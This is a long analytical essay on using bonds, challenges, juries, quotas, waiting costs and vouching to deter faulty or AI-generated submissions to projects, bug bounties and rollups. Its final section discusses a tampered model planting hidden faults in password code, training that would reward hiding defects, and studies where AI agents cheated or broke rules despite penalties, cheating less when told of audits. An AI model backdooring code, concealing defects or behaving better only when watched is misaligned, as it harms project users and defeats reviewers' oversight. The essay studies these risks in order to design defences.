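Suppose a submitter has posted a $4,500 bond and stands to gain $500 from a faulty change. A successful challenger receives half of the bond, and the project burns the rest. When the submitter realises that someone has found the fault, the submitter challenges the change from a second account and wins. The first account loses $4,500 and the second collects $2,250, so the submitter loses only half as much as the project intended.

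If challengers receive a share a of the stake S, a cheater who always collects the reward loses only (1 − a)S. To deter someone who gains G from cheating, the chance of catching them has to exceed

G / (G + (1 − a)S).

In this example, it rises from 10% to 18%. If the project paid the whole bond to the challenger, the cheater would get everything back and no amount of checking would deter them. Burning part of the bond prevents this, but it also reduces what honest challengers receive. The last column of the table shows how common faults have to be before a $20 check pays for itself.

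| Share paid to the challenger | Cheater's loss after self-challenge | Detection rate needed | Fault rate at which a check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | None is enough | 0.4% |
| 50% | $2,250 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 10% | $4,050 | 11% | 4.4% |
| 1% | $4,455 | 10% | 44% |

Arbitrum's 1% reward would be useless in code review, because few people would spend $20 on a check for a small chance of $45. It suits a rollup because node operators check the results anyway. Arbitrum says it also keeps the reward small so that honest participants don't waste effort racing each other to make every move. Claiming the reward requires an identity check, which makes it harder to collect through a second account.

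A project that depends on paid challengers can instead double the bond to $9,000 and keep burning half. The required detection rate falls back to 10% and the reward doubles, but honest submitters have to tie up twice as much money. Whatever the split, the reward must stay below the forfeited bond. If the project used its own funds to raise the reward above the bond, people could earn money by submitting faults and reporting them.

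Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, models self-challenge on optimistic rollups. The cheater can wait until an honest challenger appears, because the reward goes to whoever finishes a dispute first, and the cheater can quickly lose a dispute against their own second account. A cheater without a second account can auction the right to finish first. Lee puts the expected loss at

(1 − a)S + 2μ/(n + 1),

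where n is the number of bidders and μ is the spread in what the reward is worth to them. With nine bidders and a spread of $100, the cheater in the example loses $2,270, only $20 more than with a second account. More competition among challengers makes cheating cheaper, because it pushes the bids closer to the full reward.

The auction may attract few bidders, though. The winner keeps $10 on average, and each of the nine has a one-in-nine chance of winning, so taking part is worth about $1.10 before the cost of opening a dispute. Lee compares that cost with the winner's $10, which makes the auction look more attractive than it is.

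Lee proposes two remedies:

- **Delaying the reward.** The system holds the money until every dispute about the same result has ended, then divides it by a rule set in advance. Finishing first no longer helps, but an attacker who sees a challenge coming can file a parallel one and claim a share.
- **Hiding the challenge.** Challengers first submit a hash of their decision and reveal it later, so nobody can copy them in time. This takes two messages instead of one. The first message also hints that someone has found a problem, unless challengers sometimes send one when they have found nothing.

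A software project with a trusted maintainer has a simpler option. It can receive challenges privately and pay whoever filed first, so that the submitter learns of a challenge too late to claim the reward. If the project announces which changes it will randomly audit, a cheater can report their own change before the auditor opens it. The project should stop offering a reward for a change once that change is selected for audit.

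### Two names, two prizes

People can also profit from extra accounts in contests. Zanolini and Le studied a real contest to speed up a defence against quantum attacks, applying its published prize rules to the record of one of its two tracks. Prizes totalled $20,000, with awards for the top three in each of two periods and a $6,000 raffle pool for everyone who improved the best result by at least 3%. One solver who won $6,000 in the second period could have won $9,600 by splitting the same work between two names and taking both first and second prize. The most anyone could have gained, using three names and the raffle, was $4,167. Zanolini and Le do not suggest that anyone did this.

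The money would have come from other contestants. Suppose the first contestant raises a score from 0 to 4, and the second raises it from 4 to 14 in two steps of 5. If the two largest contributors win $600 and $400, the second contestant earns $600 and the first earns $400. If the second contestant submitted each step under a different name, they would win both prizes and the first would get nothing.

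Zanolini and Le's preferred rule pays for each improvement according to a price curve Φ that the sponsor sets in advance. An improvement from y to z earns

Φ(z) − Φ(y).

At $100 a point, the second contestant earns $1,000 whether they enter under one name or two, and the first keeps $400. The rule also leaves little reason to copy. In the real contest, someone who copied the final best entry and added the smallest improvement on record would have won the full $20,000 under a winner-take-all rule, but only $2.48 under this one.

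The guarantee holds only if scores are exact and each payment depends only on the score before and after the improvement. The price curve also needs an upper limit, or the sponsor may run out of money. If scores are noisy, the sponsor has to charge the fee for lucky results, which requires honest verifiers and a known limit on the noise.

The rule pays nothing for earlier work that made a later improvement possible, and false identities make this hard to fix. If a sponsor paid a bonus to anyone whom a later contributor credited, people could credit their own second accounts. Zanolini and Le prove that if the sponsor can't tell false credit from honest credit, and wants neither to reward the first nor to punish the second, the bonus can't exceed the cost of lying. If someone who gives false credit forfeits a $20 stake, and someone who fails to credit work they built on loses nothing by hiding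 it, the bonus can be at most $20.

Most code changes have no score, but a project can still check whether contributors would gain by using more than one name. They would not gain under a flat bond on each submission, because 20 changes need 20 bonds under any number of names. Extra names do help under monthly quotas, free first submissions and penalties that rise with each offence, so these rules work only if the project can verify who people are.

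### Filling the adjudicators' week

An adjudicator can spend as long on a groundless dispute as on a valid one. If challengers lose a $100 deposit when they are wrong, someone can fill the hypothetical project's 100 reviewer hours with 20 five-hour disputes for $2,000. The attacker might be a competitor who wants to delay a release, or a submitter who wants to get a faulty change accepted while reviewers are busy.

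Blockchain designers measure such attacks by the griefing factor, which is the damage to others divided by the attacker's loss. If reviewers' time is worth $100 an hour, the attacker loses $2,000 to waste $10,000 of it, a factor of 5. A $500 deposit would lower the factor to 1. The attacker would be paying for the additional work if the project gave forfeited deposits to the adjudicators instead of burning them, and could find extra adjudicators at short notice.

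Wasted time may be the smaller part of the damage. A week without random audits lets other cheats go unpunished. If a challenged change becomes final when the window closes, even though nobody has judged the dispute, an attacker can file 20 false challenges to keep reviewers from reaching a valid one in time. If the fault they miss does $50,000 of harm, the griefing factor is 30.

The project can prevent this by holding every challenged change until someone has judged it, and by reserving some hours for audits. The attack can then delay changes but can't get faults accepted. To make long delays expensive, the project could raise the deposit by 10% for each dispute already open. Starting at $100, 20 disputes would cost about $5,700 and 40 would cost $44,000. However, the first honest challenger after 20 false disputes would need $673, so an attacker could also use the rising price to keep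 honest challengers out.

Barbosa and colleagues suggest limiting the number of active challenges per person and judging them in random order. A valid challenge among 20 false ones would then wait behind ten of them on average. The limit again depends on verified identities.

They also estimate how many jurors a platform needs. If λ disputes arrive per day, each takes n jurors h hours, and each juror volunteers a hours a day, the pool has to contain at least

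λnh/a

people. They conclude that jury capacity is not a fundamental bottleneck, but their examples combine disputes per hour with juror hours per day, which makes the pools 24 times too small. A community with 100 disputes a day, 21 jurors on each for half an hour, and two hours a day from each volunteer needs 525 jurors, whereas their table gives 22. The estimate also treats λ as a feature of ordinary use, but during an attack the attacker chooses it.

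### How BoLD limits delay

On a rollup, this kind of attack delays withdrawals, which have to wait until disputes end. An attacker who could start a new dispute each time one ended could delay withdrawals until their money ran out.

BoLD, Arbitrum's dispute protocol, prevents this by attaching each claim to a version of the chain's history instead of to the account that posted it. All honest participants defend the same history, so any of them can make the next move, even if they have never communicated. They can also answer every false claim in parallel. A claim wins once it has gone unanswered for a total of seven days. A dispute can begin at the end of the initial window, which also lasts about seven days, so the longest total delay is 14 days. Arbitrum explains that additional disputes don't extend this delay.

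The protocol limits how long an attack can last, and the bond makes even that delay expensive for the attacker. In October 2024, Arbitrum One held about $3.4 billion. At 5% annual interest, delaying access to all of it by an extra week would cost users $3.27 million. The bond for posting a result was 3,600 ETH, then worth about $9.2 million, so an attacker who gave it up to cause that delay would lose almost three times as much as the users. The griefing factor, which is the users' loss divided by the attacker's, is about 0.36.

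Honest defenders also need money during a dispute. An attacker who posts several bonds at one level can force them to post as many at the next level down. Arbitrum therefore makes each bond roughly six or seven times as large as the one below it. By Arbitrum's calculation, attackers have to spend $6.46 for every $1 that defenders need, even when Ethereum's transaction fees are very high. Raising that ratio to 1,000 to 1 would require a bond of a million ETH, about $2.6 billion at the time.

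Defenders get their money back if they win, but they have to raise it first. At a ratio of 6.46, an attacker with $1 billion could force them to raise $155 million. Arbitrum lets strangers pool funds for this without having to trust each other. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes using the winnings from each round of disputes to pay for about twice as many in the next. Someone who can afford only one dispute at first could then defeat 1,000 opponents in ten rounds.

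A project with human adjudicators can copy the second idea more easily than the first. If it pays winners promptly, an honest challenger can use the money from early disputes to fund later ones. But it can't settle every dispute in parallel, because 200 disputes at five hours each take ten weeks of the reviewers' time in any order.

### Keeping a challenge from arriving

An attacker can also stop honest moves from reaching the adjudicator. On Ethereum, a different participant, called a proposer, decides what goes into each block of transactions, and an attacker can pay proposers to leave the defender's moves out. In *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, Berger, Felten, Mamageishvili and Sudakov calculate how much money this takes. If the window contains T blocks and the defender has to make N moves, an attacker with budget A can defeat a defender with budget D exactly when

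A ≥ D(T − N + 1)/N.

The defender's best plan is to offer D/N for each move and keep trying. The attacker has to match that offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks, while the defender pays only for the N moves that get through.

On Arbitrum, the window covers about 50,000 blocks and the defender needs at most about 60 moves. Against an attacker with $10 billion, roughly the value of the assets at risk, the defender needs $12 million. About 2% of proposers run default software that accepts the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a move out of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block, which costs about 60 times what the defender spends. This lowers the amount the defender needs to $5.6 million. If Ethereum let about 20 proposers contribute to each block, the defender would need less than $1 million.

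The $12 million figure is low mainly because the window is long. With a one-day window, the first formula gives $84 million. Berger and colleagues assume that the attacker always sees the defender's offer before responding, which favours the attacker. But they consider only one dispute at a time, and someone who opened several could force the defender to make more moves, though they would have to post a bond for each dispute.

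Whoever runs a software project's issue tracker may be able to delete or hide a challenge, even though the project has no proposers to bribe. Challengers therefore need a second way to file and enough time to discover that the first one failed.

### A bribe that costs nothing

An attacker can also target the people who decide disputes. In 2015, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin described a bribe that costs the attacker nothing if it succeeds. It works on juries that pay only the members who vote with the majority.

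Suppose each juror in the majority earns $50. A briber promises $51 to anyone who votes for the wrong verdict, but only if that verdict loses.

| | The right verdict wins | The wrong verdict wins |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes for the right verdict | $50 | $0 |
| Juror votes for the wrong verdict | $51, from the briber | $50, from the jury's usual pay |

A juror who cares only about money does better by voting for the wrong verdict, whatever the others do. If all the jurors reason this way, the wrong verdict wins, they receive the jury's usual pay for it, and the briber owes nothing. The briber must make the promise believable, for example by locking the money in a program that pays automatically. On a jury of 21, at most ten people can vote for the wrong verdict and lose, so $510 is enough to cover the promised bribes.

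Paying jurors the same amount however they vote makes this harder. Once the wrong verdict is winning, a juror gains nothing by supporting it, so even a slight preference for honesty breaks the scheme. But the briber can still buy votes outright, and jurors on fixed pay lose nothing by accepting. It also helps if jurors can't prove how they voted, because then the briber can't tell whom to pay. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, recommends secret ballots, a separate panel for each vote, and larger panels with higher bonds on appeal.

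These defences make a verdict more expensive to buy, but not impossible. *Accord* (2026), a design for arbitration on the Solana blockchain, says applications should submit only disputes worth less than it would cost to buy a majority of the jurors' stake or to bribe jurors, whichever is cheaper. In its example, a client and a developer disagree over $2,000, and each juror who votes with the majority earns $7 plus a share of what the others forfeit. The $7 alone protects very little, so most of the security has to come from the jurors' stakes and the possibility of an appeal.

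### The Ukraine minerals vote

Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on real events, settles bets much as an optimistic rollup confirms results. Someone posts a bond and proposes an answer, which stands unless another person disputes it within a period of two hours to two days. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed answers, and those who vote incorrectly lose part of their stake. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. The system's security depends on votes costing more to buy than an attacker could win.

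In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market settled on "yes" even though nobody had signed a deal. ForkLog repeated an allegation that one large holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack. Another report, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, identified an account with about 1.3 million tokens and found that nobody seemed to have made a large profit.

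Polymarket conceded that the market had settled too soon but said this was not a "market failure" and gave no refunds, according to cryptonewz (2025). The company promised clearer rules.

A quarter of the votes could not have decided the result without support from other holders. Some of them may have sincerely read the question that way. Others may have expected "yes" to win and voted for it to avoid a penalty, a danger *SoK* also points out. This resembles Buterin's bribe. If the system treats the majority's answer as correct, it penalizes those who voted for the truth instead of the large holder who won. An attacker who already owns the tokens doesn't have to buy them, so the attack may cost much less than the design assumes, unless it lowers the token's price.

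Since August 2025, Polymarket has used a version of the system that accepts proposals only from approved accounts. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that five accounts made 71% of the proposals that November, and that 99.9% of first proposals matched the final result. Better proposals mean fewer disputes go to a vote, but they don't change who votes. In October 2025, *SoK* found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and that 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a result.

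Larger bets have since been disputed over their wording. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that token holders voted in December 2025 on whether a limited launch of Polymarket's own American site counted as "live", with $59 million at stake. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that depended, in June 2026, on whether an interim agreement with Iran met a requirement for "permanent" peace. A vague question makes manipulation harder to recognise, because a bribed vote can look like an honest reading of the rules. A project that lets a jury decide whether a change is "low quality" has the same problem.

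### Drawing jurors at random

Instead of letting everyone with a stake vote, a project can draw a small jury at random. Barbosa and colleagues calculate how well this protects against collusion. Suppose that a share p of the pool, less than half, will vote together for the wrong verdict. The chance that they form a majority on a jury of n people is at most

exp[−2n(½ − p)²].

With 21 jurors and 10% colluders, this limit is 0.12%, and the true chance in a large pool is only about one in 770,000. But the true chance rises quickly as colluders become more common, to about 0.1% if they make up 20% of the pool, 2.6% at 30% and 17% at 40%.

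The calculation assumes that the share of colluders is known and fixed. If anyone can register under several names, an attacker can add 67 false jurors to an honest pool of 100 and control 40% of the enlarged pool. Copies of one AI model could also vote the same way without agreeing to. An attacker who bribes jurors after the draw needs to bribe only 11, however large and honest the rest of the pool is.

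Colluders can also get around the limit by trying repeatedly. In Barbosa and colleagues' scheme, if one challenge fails, the next challenger in the queue can try, so colluders need to win only once. With 30% colluders, a group that kept challenging the same sound contribution would fail about 37 times on average before drawing a favourable jury. At $2,100 for each failed challenge, that would cost about $78,000, so the bond protects the submitter only if the colluders have less than that to gain.

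Larger juries make collusion and repeated attempts harder, but they make it easier to exhaust the reviewers. With 21 jurors on each dispute, an attacker needs only nine disputes to use up the project's review time for the week.

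## Who can afford a stake, and stakes not paid in money

Larger deposits make most of these attacks more expensive, but they also keep out honest people who have little money.

### What $100 means to different people

Wealth matters less than one might expect when the reward is also money. With a $1,000 reward and a $100 bond that the company keeps if the report fails, a report is worth sending if it has at least a 9% chance of success. This threshold is the same for a student and a millionaire, as long as both care only about the average result.

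People with small savings can rarely reason that way. Suppose halving someone's savings hurts them as much as doubling the savings would help. A researcher with $500 would then need at least a 17% chance of success for sending the report to be worthwhile, and one with $150 would need 35%. Someone with $90 couldn't send it at all.

The gap is wider when the reward is credit. Suppose a student who earns $10 an hour and an engineer who earns $100 would each give up ten hours' pay to have a change accepted. Acceptance is worth $100 to the student and $1,000 to the engineer, so with a $100 bond, submitting is worthwhile for the student only above a 50% chance of acceptance and for the engineer above 9%. A company that values acceptance at $20,000 would submit anything with a chance above 0.5%. The student doesn't submit a change with a 40% chance, while reviewers have to read company changes that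 will probably be rejected. This is unfair to the student and wastes review time, because the bond selects for wealth as well as confidence in the work.

A project could ask for a smaller stake from people who earn less. But it would have to check their incomes, and companies could pay the smaller stake by submitting through students.

Volunteers also have to look after the money. If the hypothetical project with 1,000 changes a week takes a $100 deposit for each and returns it after a week, it always holds about $100,000 that belongs to strangers. If one deposit in 50 leads to an hour of correspondence about a late refund or a disputed verdict, the correspondence takes 20 hours a week, a fifth of the reviewers' time. This kind of work was one reason curl decided against deposits.

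### Paying with a verified person's time

Naito would let each person send a limited number of ordinary submissions free of charge, and ask for something extra from anyone who exceeds the limit or sends an unusually long one. Whatever the institution asks for has to meet four requirements:

- **No judgment of content.** Submitters can learn to fool an AI judge, and a human judge uses up the time that the scheme should save.
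- **No growing demand on reviewers.** Handling the extra submissions must not take more reviewer time as their number rises.
- **A cost in a verified person's time.** Identity checks stop people from getting a new allowance with each new account. The cost is in time because some people have thousands of times as much money as others, but everyone has the same number of hours in a day.
- **A separate cost for each submission.** No single payment or certificate may clear several.

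Deposits fail the third requirement. A fee high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other people, and a company that expects to earn more than the fee can pay it repeatedly. A deposit that covers many submissions, like the one on Arbitrum, also fails the fourth requirement.

Naito describes a waiting room to show that something can meet all four. The submitter shows an identity document at an office, waits, shows it again and receives a passcode that admits one submission. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold for length and complexity requires a 16-hour wait, which the submitter can split into several sessions. An AI can write 100,000 drafts at almost no cost, but submitting them all would take 100,000 waits.

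Companies could hire people to wait for them. Naito accepts this because each person still spends time waiting, so the number of submissions depends on how many people a company can mobilise. But hiring turns the wait back into a monetary cost, which is $60 for two hours at $30 an hour. Naito suggests a remote version, with identity checks at the start and end of an online session, but concedes that it would be easier to delegate. Someone who could hire people at $3 an hour would pay $6 per submission, much less than the $100 deposits that some bug bounties charge.

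### The case for money

Waiting is a heavy burden on honest people because nobody can give the time back. A submitter who is right 95% of the time loses an average of $3 per submission on a $60 bond that the institution keeps after every failure. If the submitter's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-hour wait uses up $60 worth of it every time.

Nobody else gains from the wait either. Sixteen hours at $30 an hour is $480, enough to pay for almost five hours of review at $100 an hour. Fees and forfeited bonds can therefore fund more review, while waiting only reduces demand for it.

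A bond can be returned to honest submitters, but someone has to decide whether to return it, which violates Naito's first two requirements. A fee meets both requirements but is not refunded. An institution therefore has to choose between spending some reviewer time on refunds and requiring everyone to give up money or time.

Naito acknowledges that making everyone wait the same number of hours doesn't make the wait fair. Waiting is hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, and such burdens tend to fall most heavily on those with the fewest resources. The identity checks create personal data that the institution has to protect. Many countries guarantee prompt handling of applications, so a public office might need a change in the law before it could make anyone wait. Naito suggests a maximum wait, exemptions for hardship and credits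 for people whose submissions took less time to review than the score predicted. But the exemptions need limits, or people will use them to submit in bulk.

### A median delay of three years

Naito used a simulation to estimate how much time such a scheme might gain. It compares two imaginary institutions under 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. One only hires and trains reviewers. The other also limits submissions per person and uses the score for length and complexity to discourage heavy submissions, but its capacity grows more slowly because running the scheme takes resources. In the main version, the number of submissions grows by 10% to 27% a year until the limit stops it at twice the starting level, and the time needed to review each one grows by 10% to 40% a year.

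In the median case, review becomes overloaded in year five without the scheme and in year eight with it. The median gain is three years, and the scheme delays overload in 91% of the combinations.

This result depends heavily on Naito's assumptions that the score initially removes 50% to 95% of the load and that this effect fades over 5 to 50 years as people learn to get around it. There is no evidence for either range, because nobody has tried the scheme. If the effect fades within about six years, the scheme comes out ahead in fewer than half of the combinations, and Naito thinks that people with AI tools might learn to get around the score in only one or two years. The simulation also doesn't model how people respond to waiting, so it can't show whether a two-hour wait would deter anyone.

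The scheme delays the shortage but doesn't end it. In year ten of the median case, it cuts the share of demand that reviewers can't handle from 82% to 50%. By year 20, that share exceeds 90% with or without the scheme.

The limit on submissions per person is the more dependable part. If running it takes nothing away from hiring, the limit never does worse than hiring alone, and it delays overload by a median of three years in fields where submissions grow by 50% to 100% a year. If the time per submission doesn't grow, the limit prevents overload throughout the 30-year simulation. Naito therefore recommends that journals and private platforms start with limits tied to verified identities.

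### Fees for papers and stories

In 2026, the AI conference IJCAI charged frequent submitters without charging everyone. It asked for $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors had another submission. A student with only one paper lost the waiver if their supervisor had co-authored five other submissions, though the supervisor's laboratory could probably pay.

IJCAI said the money would support its reviewers. If a paper needs three reviews, $100 comes to about $33 for each, which is a reasonable thank-you but doesn't pay for the hours a careful review takes.

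The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld considered a submission fee and decided against it. The magazine closed to submissions in February 2023, after receiving about 500 AI-written stories that month, and reopened in March. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said a fee would sacrifice too many legitimate authors.

The economics of publishing fiction support that decision. Suppose a magazine pays $500 for a story and accepts one in 100. The average submission earns its author $5, so a $5 fee would take all of it. A deposit that the magazine keeps after every rejection is hardly better, because even good authors receive mostly rejections. The magazine could instead return the deposit for any story written by a person, but it can't reliably tell human stories from AI ones. Deposits work best where honest submitters usually succeed, or where reviewers can tell an honest failure from a lack of effort.

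### What people lose instead of money

People can put other things at risk when they submit work, and each of these leaves somebody with little to lose.

| | Cost of a failed submission | Who has little to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Money bond | The deposit | Wealthy companies |
| Waiting | The hours, which a successful submission also costs | Anyone who can hire cheap labour |
| Reputation score | Standing, and the privileges that go with it | Newcomers, including people on their second account |
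| Vouching | Access to the project | People who don't plan to come back |
| Reviewing duty | Hours of reviewing, and one's own paper if the reviews are bad | People who let a chatbot write their reviews |
| Quota | A place that a better submission could have had | People with only one thing to send |

**Reputation** can be staked without money, so a student can build as much of it as a company. But it takes time to earn, which favors established members much as a cash bond favors the rich. Someone with hundreds of accepted reports can submit a few careless ones and keep their standing, while a newcomer may be shut out after one. A low score also has little effect if its owner can open a new account. HackerOne can verify researchers' identities, and some of its customers admit only verified researchers. This makes a bad record harder to escape, but newcomers still have no reputation to stake.

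With **vouching**, someone already in the project answers for the newcomer. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, adopted it on 15 February 2026, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Bad pull requests had risen about tenfold. Newcomers now have to ask for a vouch in their own words before sending code, and Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone without one. Repeat offenders go on a public list that other projects can use to block them. For someone who hopes to work in open source, being listed could do far more harm than losing $100, and a mistaken listing would be much harder to put right than a mistaken forfeit.

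A request takes less time to read than a pull request, but an AI can word the request to suit the maintainers. One vouch also covers everything the person sends later, so it fails Naito's fourth requirement. Someone could earn a vouch with one careful fix and then send code in bulk until the maintainers noticed.

arXiv has a similar rule for papers. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to endorse them, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Submissions still reached a record in September. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes on arXiv's behalf that repositories are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author, and checking newcomers does nothing about that.

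**A reviewing duty** adds review capacity directly, whereas forfeited bonds at best bring in money to pay for it. If each paper needs three reviews and its authors must write three for other people's papers, capacity grows as fast as submissions, and the overload Naito predicts need not happen. Quality is a problem because people who are forced to review have a strong incentive to hand the job to a chatbot. A conference can respond by putting the reviewer's own paper at risk, as ICML did over reviews that broke its rules on AI. The duty suits software less well, because a newcomer rarely knows a project well enough to judge other people's changes.

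A project can also ask for a minute of human attention. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, which makes software for AI agents, requires contributors to sign a legal agreement in a web browser. If they haven't signed after a week, the maintainers close the pull request and invite them to reopen it once they have. Signing is no harder for a student than for a company, and the requirement filters out pull requests that no person is following. It will stop working when people trust their agents to log in and sign for them.

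### Quotas at Apple and arXiv

Apple introduced a cap on each researcher's open bug reports in June 2026 without disclosing the number, according to Ticong. Researchers at the cap can submit another report only when Apple closes one, so they can submit fewer reports if Apple takes longer to review them. If the cap were five and Apple took three months to close each report, a researcher could submit 20 a year.

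The security company Bynario ran into this limit. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. At 20 a year, reporting 50 would take two and a half years. Bynario reached its limit after sending five reports in 2026, and then couldn't report a flaw that might have let an attacker take full control of a Mac. Apple contacted the company after the *Financial Times* learned of the case. Apple says researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time," according to 9to5Mac. Someone at Apple then has to decide who deserves an increase, which takes time, though less than reading 50 reports.

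The cap makes a productive researcher choose carefully, because a weak report takes a place that a strong one could have had. It has no such effect on someone with a single bad report to send, and a thousand such people can still fill the queue. Under its *Terms and Conditions*, Apple can also impose a stronger penalty by expelling people who repeatedly send false claims, including AI-generated reports that no human has validated.

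arXiv's limit is two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. They led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

The limit took effect on 1 October, and there were about 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. Doubling in two years means growth of just under 3% a month, so the limit caused no visible slowdown in its first month. There might have been even more papers without it, and one month is too short to judge.

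The effect will probably be small, though. Only 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce 42,000. As the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the limit also applies to whoever submits the paper, not to all its authors. Co-authors can therefore take turns, and a group of ten could submit 20 papers a month.

Rejected papers count towards arXiv's submission limit, according to Avasthi (2026), who objects that the amount of science arXiv can publish now depends on how much time its volunteer moderators have. Accepted papers count too, so a submission slot works like a fee that even good authors don't get back. arXiv could make it work more like a bond by returning the slot when it accepts a paper. Reliable authors could then publish as much as they liked, while people who sent junk would soon run out of slots. But the number of submissions would no longer be firmly capped,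 and moderators would have to reject the right papers.

### What open-source projects have chosen

Few projects have written rules about AI, and those that have rarely limit the number of submissions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found policies on AI contributions in 245 (12%) of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. It added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations. About 83% of the 281 policies allow or encourage AI-assisted code and 15% forbid it. Two thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by testing the code and being able to explain it.

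The policies contain 188 measures against low-quality AI work. Of these, 91 close pull requests after little or no review, 39 ban people and 26 forbid fully autonomous agents. Nine restrict newcomers or outsiders, three limit the number of pull requests and three publicly denounce offenders. None of the ten types of measure that Hora and colleagues identified is a deposit or a fee.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the reasoning behind the rules that 67 projects and communities had in February 2026. Forty mainly accept AI-assisted work on special conditions, such as disclosure and a human who takes responsibility. Another 14 mainly exclude it, often because of doubts about copyright, and 13 apply their ordinary quality standards whether or not anyone used AI. Changing the rewards, as curl did, was one of the rarest strategies. Yang and colleagues chose projects that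 had explicit rules and then followed links to others, so these figures don't show how common each approach is in open source generally.

Projects that set numerical limits mostly apply them to newcomers. Since March 2026, llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, has allowed new contributors one open pull request at a time, according to codenote. This hardly hinders an honest beginner, since few people start with several changes at once. The same limit at Kyverno would have stopped whoever opened 20 pull requests there in 15 minutes, if they used one account.

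Closing pull requests unread is much more popular than deposits because it takes seconds, needs no payment system and doesn't require maintainers to hold anyone's money. But it also imposes a kind of stake, because the contributor loses whatever effort went into the change. That effort is almost nothing for someone who had an agent write the change, but it may be a whole weekend's work for a beginner.

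## When AI systems submit, challenge and check

An AI agent has no money or free time of its own to lose. When it submits a change, the money at risk belongs to its operator, the person or company that runs it. A bond improves the agent's work only if the operator responds to the losses or passes them on to the model in some form.

### Whose behaviour a bond changes

An operator can lose fewer bonds by choosing a better model, giving it better instructions or checking its work before sending it. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are defective, and a project takes a $100 bond whenever its reviewers find a defect. If the reviewers open one change in five, the operator loses an average of $2 per change. A second AI pass that costs 50 cents per change and halves the defect rate would save $1, so it is worth buying. An engineer who charged $50 per change and cut the defect rate to 1% would save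 only $1.80. The bond would have to be almost $2,800 before hiring the engineer made financial sense. A modest bond therefore gives operators a reason to buy more automated checking, some of which the project could have run itself, but not to hire a human reader.

The operator can also write the bond into the agent's instructions, for example by telling it to hold back any bug report whose chance of success is too low to justify the deposit. This works only if the agent can estimate that chance.

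A developer could train a model on the results of its submissions, counting each forfeited bond as a penalty. But a project keeps a bond only when someone finds a defect, so the training would reward the model for hiding defects as well as for avoiding them.

A bond is weakest against a model with aims its operator doesn't share. For example, someone might tamper with a model so that it inserts a hidden fault whenever it works on password code. The operator's loss doesn't affect what the model is trying to do, however large the bond is. The bond can still give the operator a reason to look for the problem and stop using the model. But the operator may be no better than the project's reviewers at spotting a well-hidden fault, and can't lose more than they own.

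### How models respond to penalties

Experiments on whether penalties change a model's behaviour have given mixed results. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of AI agents and punished those that committed crimes. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study but carried on. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. This is good evidence that an agent's instructions can outweigh a penalty, but we can't infer much from it about agents with ordinary instructions.

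In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents earned points by choosing content to post. They picked harmful content 63.3% of the time after a post was removed, compared with 34.5% after a round without a removal. This comparison probably overstates the effect of removal, because agents that prefer harmful content also have more posts removed. More tellingly, nine of the ten agents in one tournament would have scored higher without their harmful choices. They broke the rules at a loss, which should not happen under the usual theory of deterrence.

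*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested LLMs in a game where four players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. People usually contribute more when they can punish each other, but the models did not, whatever their size.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 cheated in 75% of attempts when told that a human audited every change, compared with 97% without that notice. The notice made no clear difference to DeepSeek (67% without it, 63% with it) or Qwen (68% without it, 70% with it). A threat to shut the model down had no effect, but repeated failure and criticism raised cheating across the three models from 68% to 86%. These results are exploratory, and most come from analyses that the researchers designed after seeing the main results. If they hold up, a project that keeps rejecting an agent's work and asking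 for another attempt could make cheating more likely.

Some evidence also suggests that models respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models chose between contracts and decided how much effort to put in. The models preferred enforceable incentives over relying on trust, and those that deliberated longer behaved more as game theory predicts.

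A model that tries to exploit a penalty rule may do it badly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested reputation penalties for AI sellers in a simulated marketplace. The rule ignored a low rate of complaints, since some would be mistaken. A model told to lie just enough to stay within this margin lied far too much, and its reputation collapsed. Similarly, a project can set a bond that makes cheating unprofitable and still receive faulty work from an agent that miscalculates.

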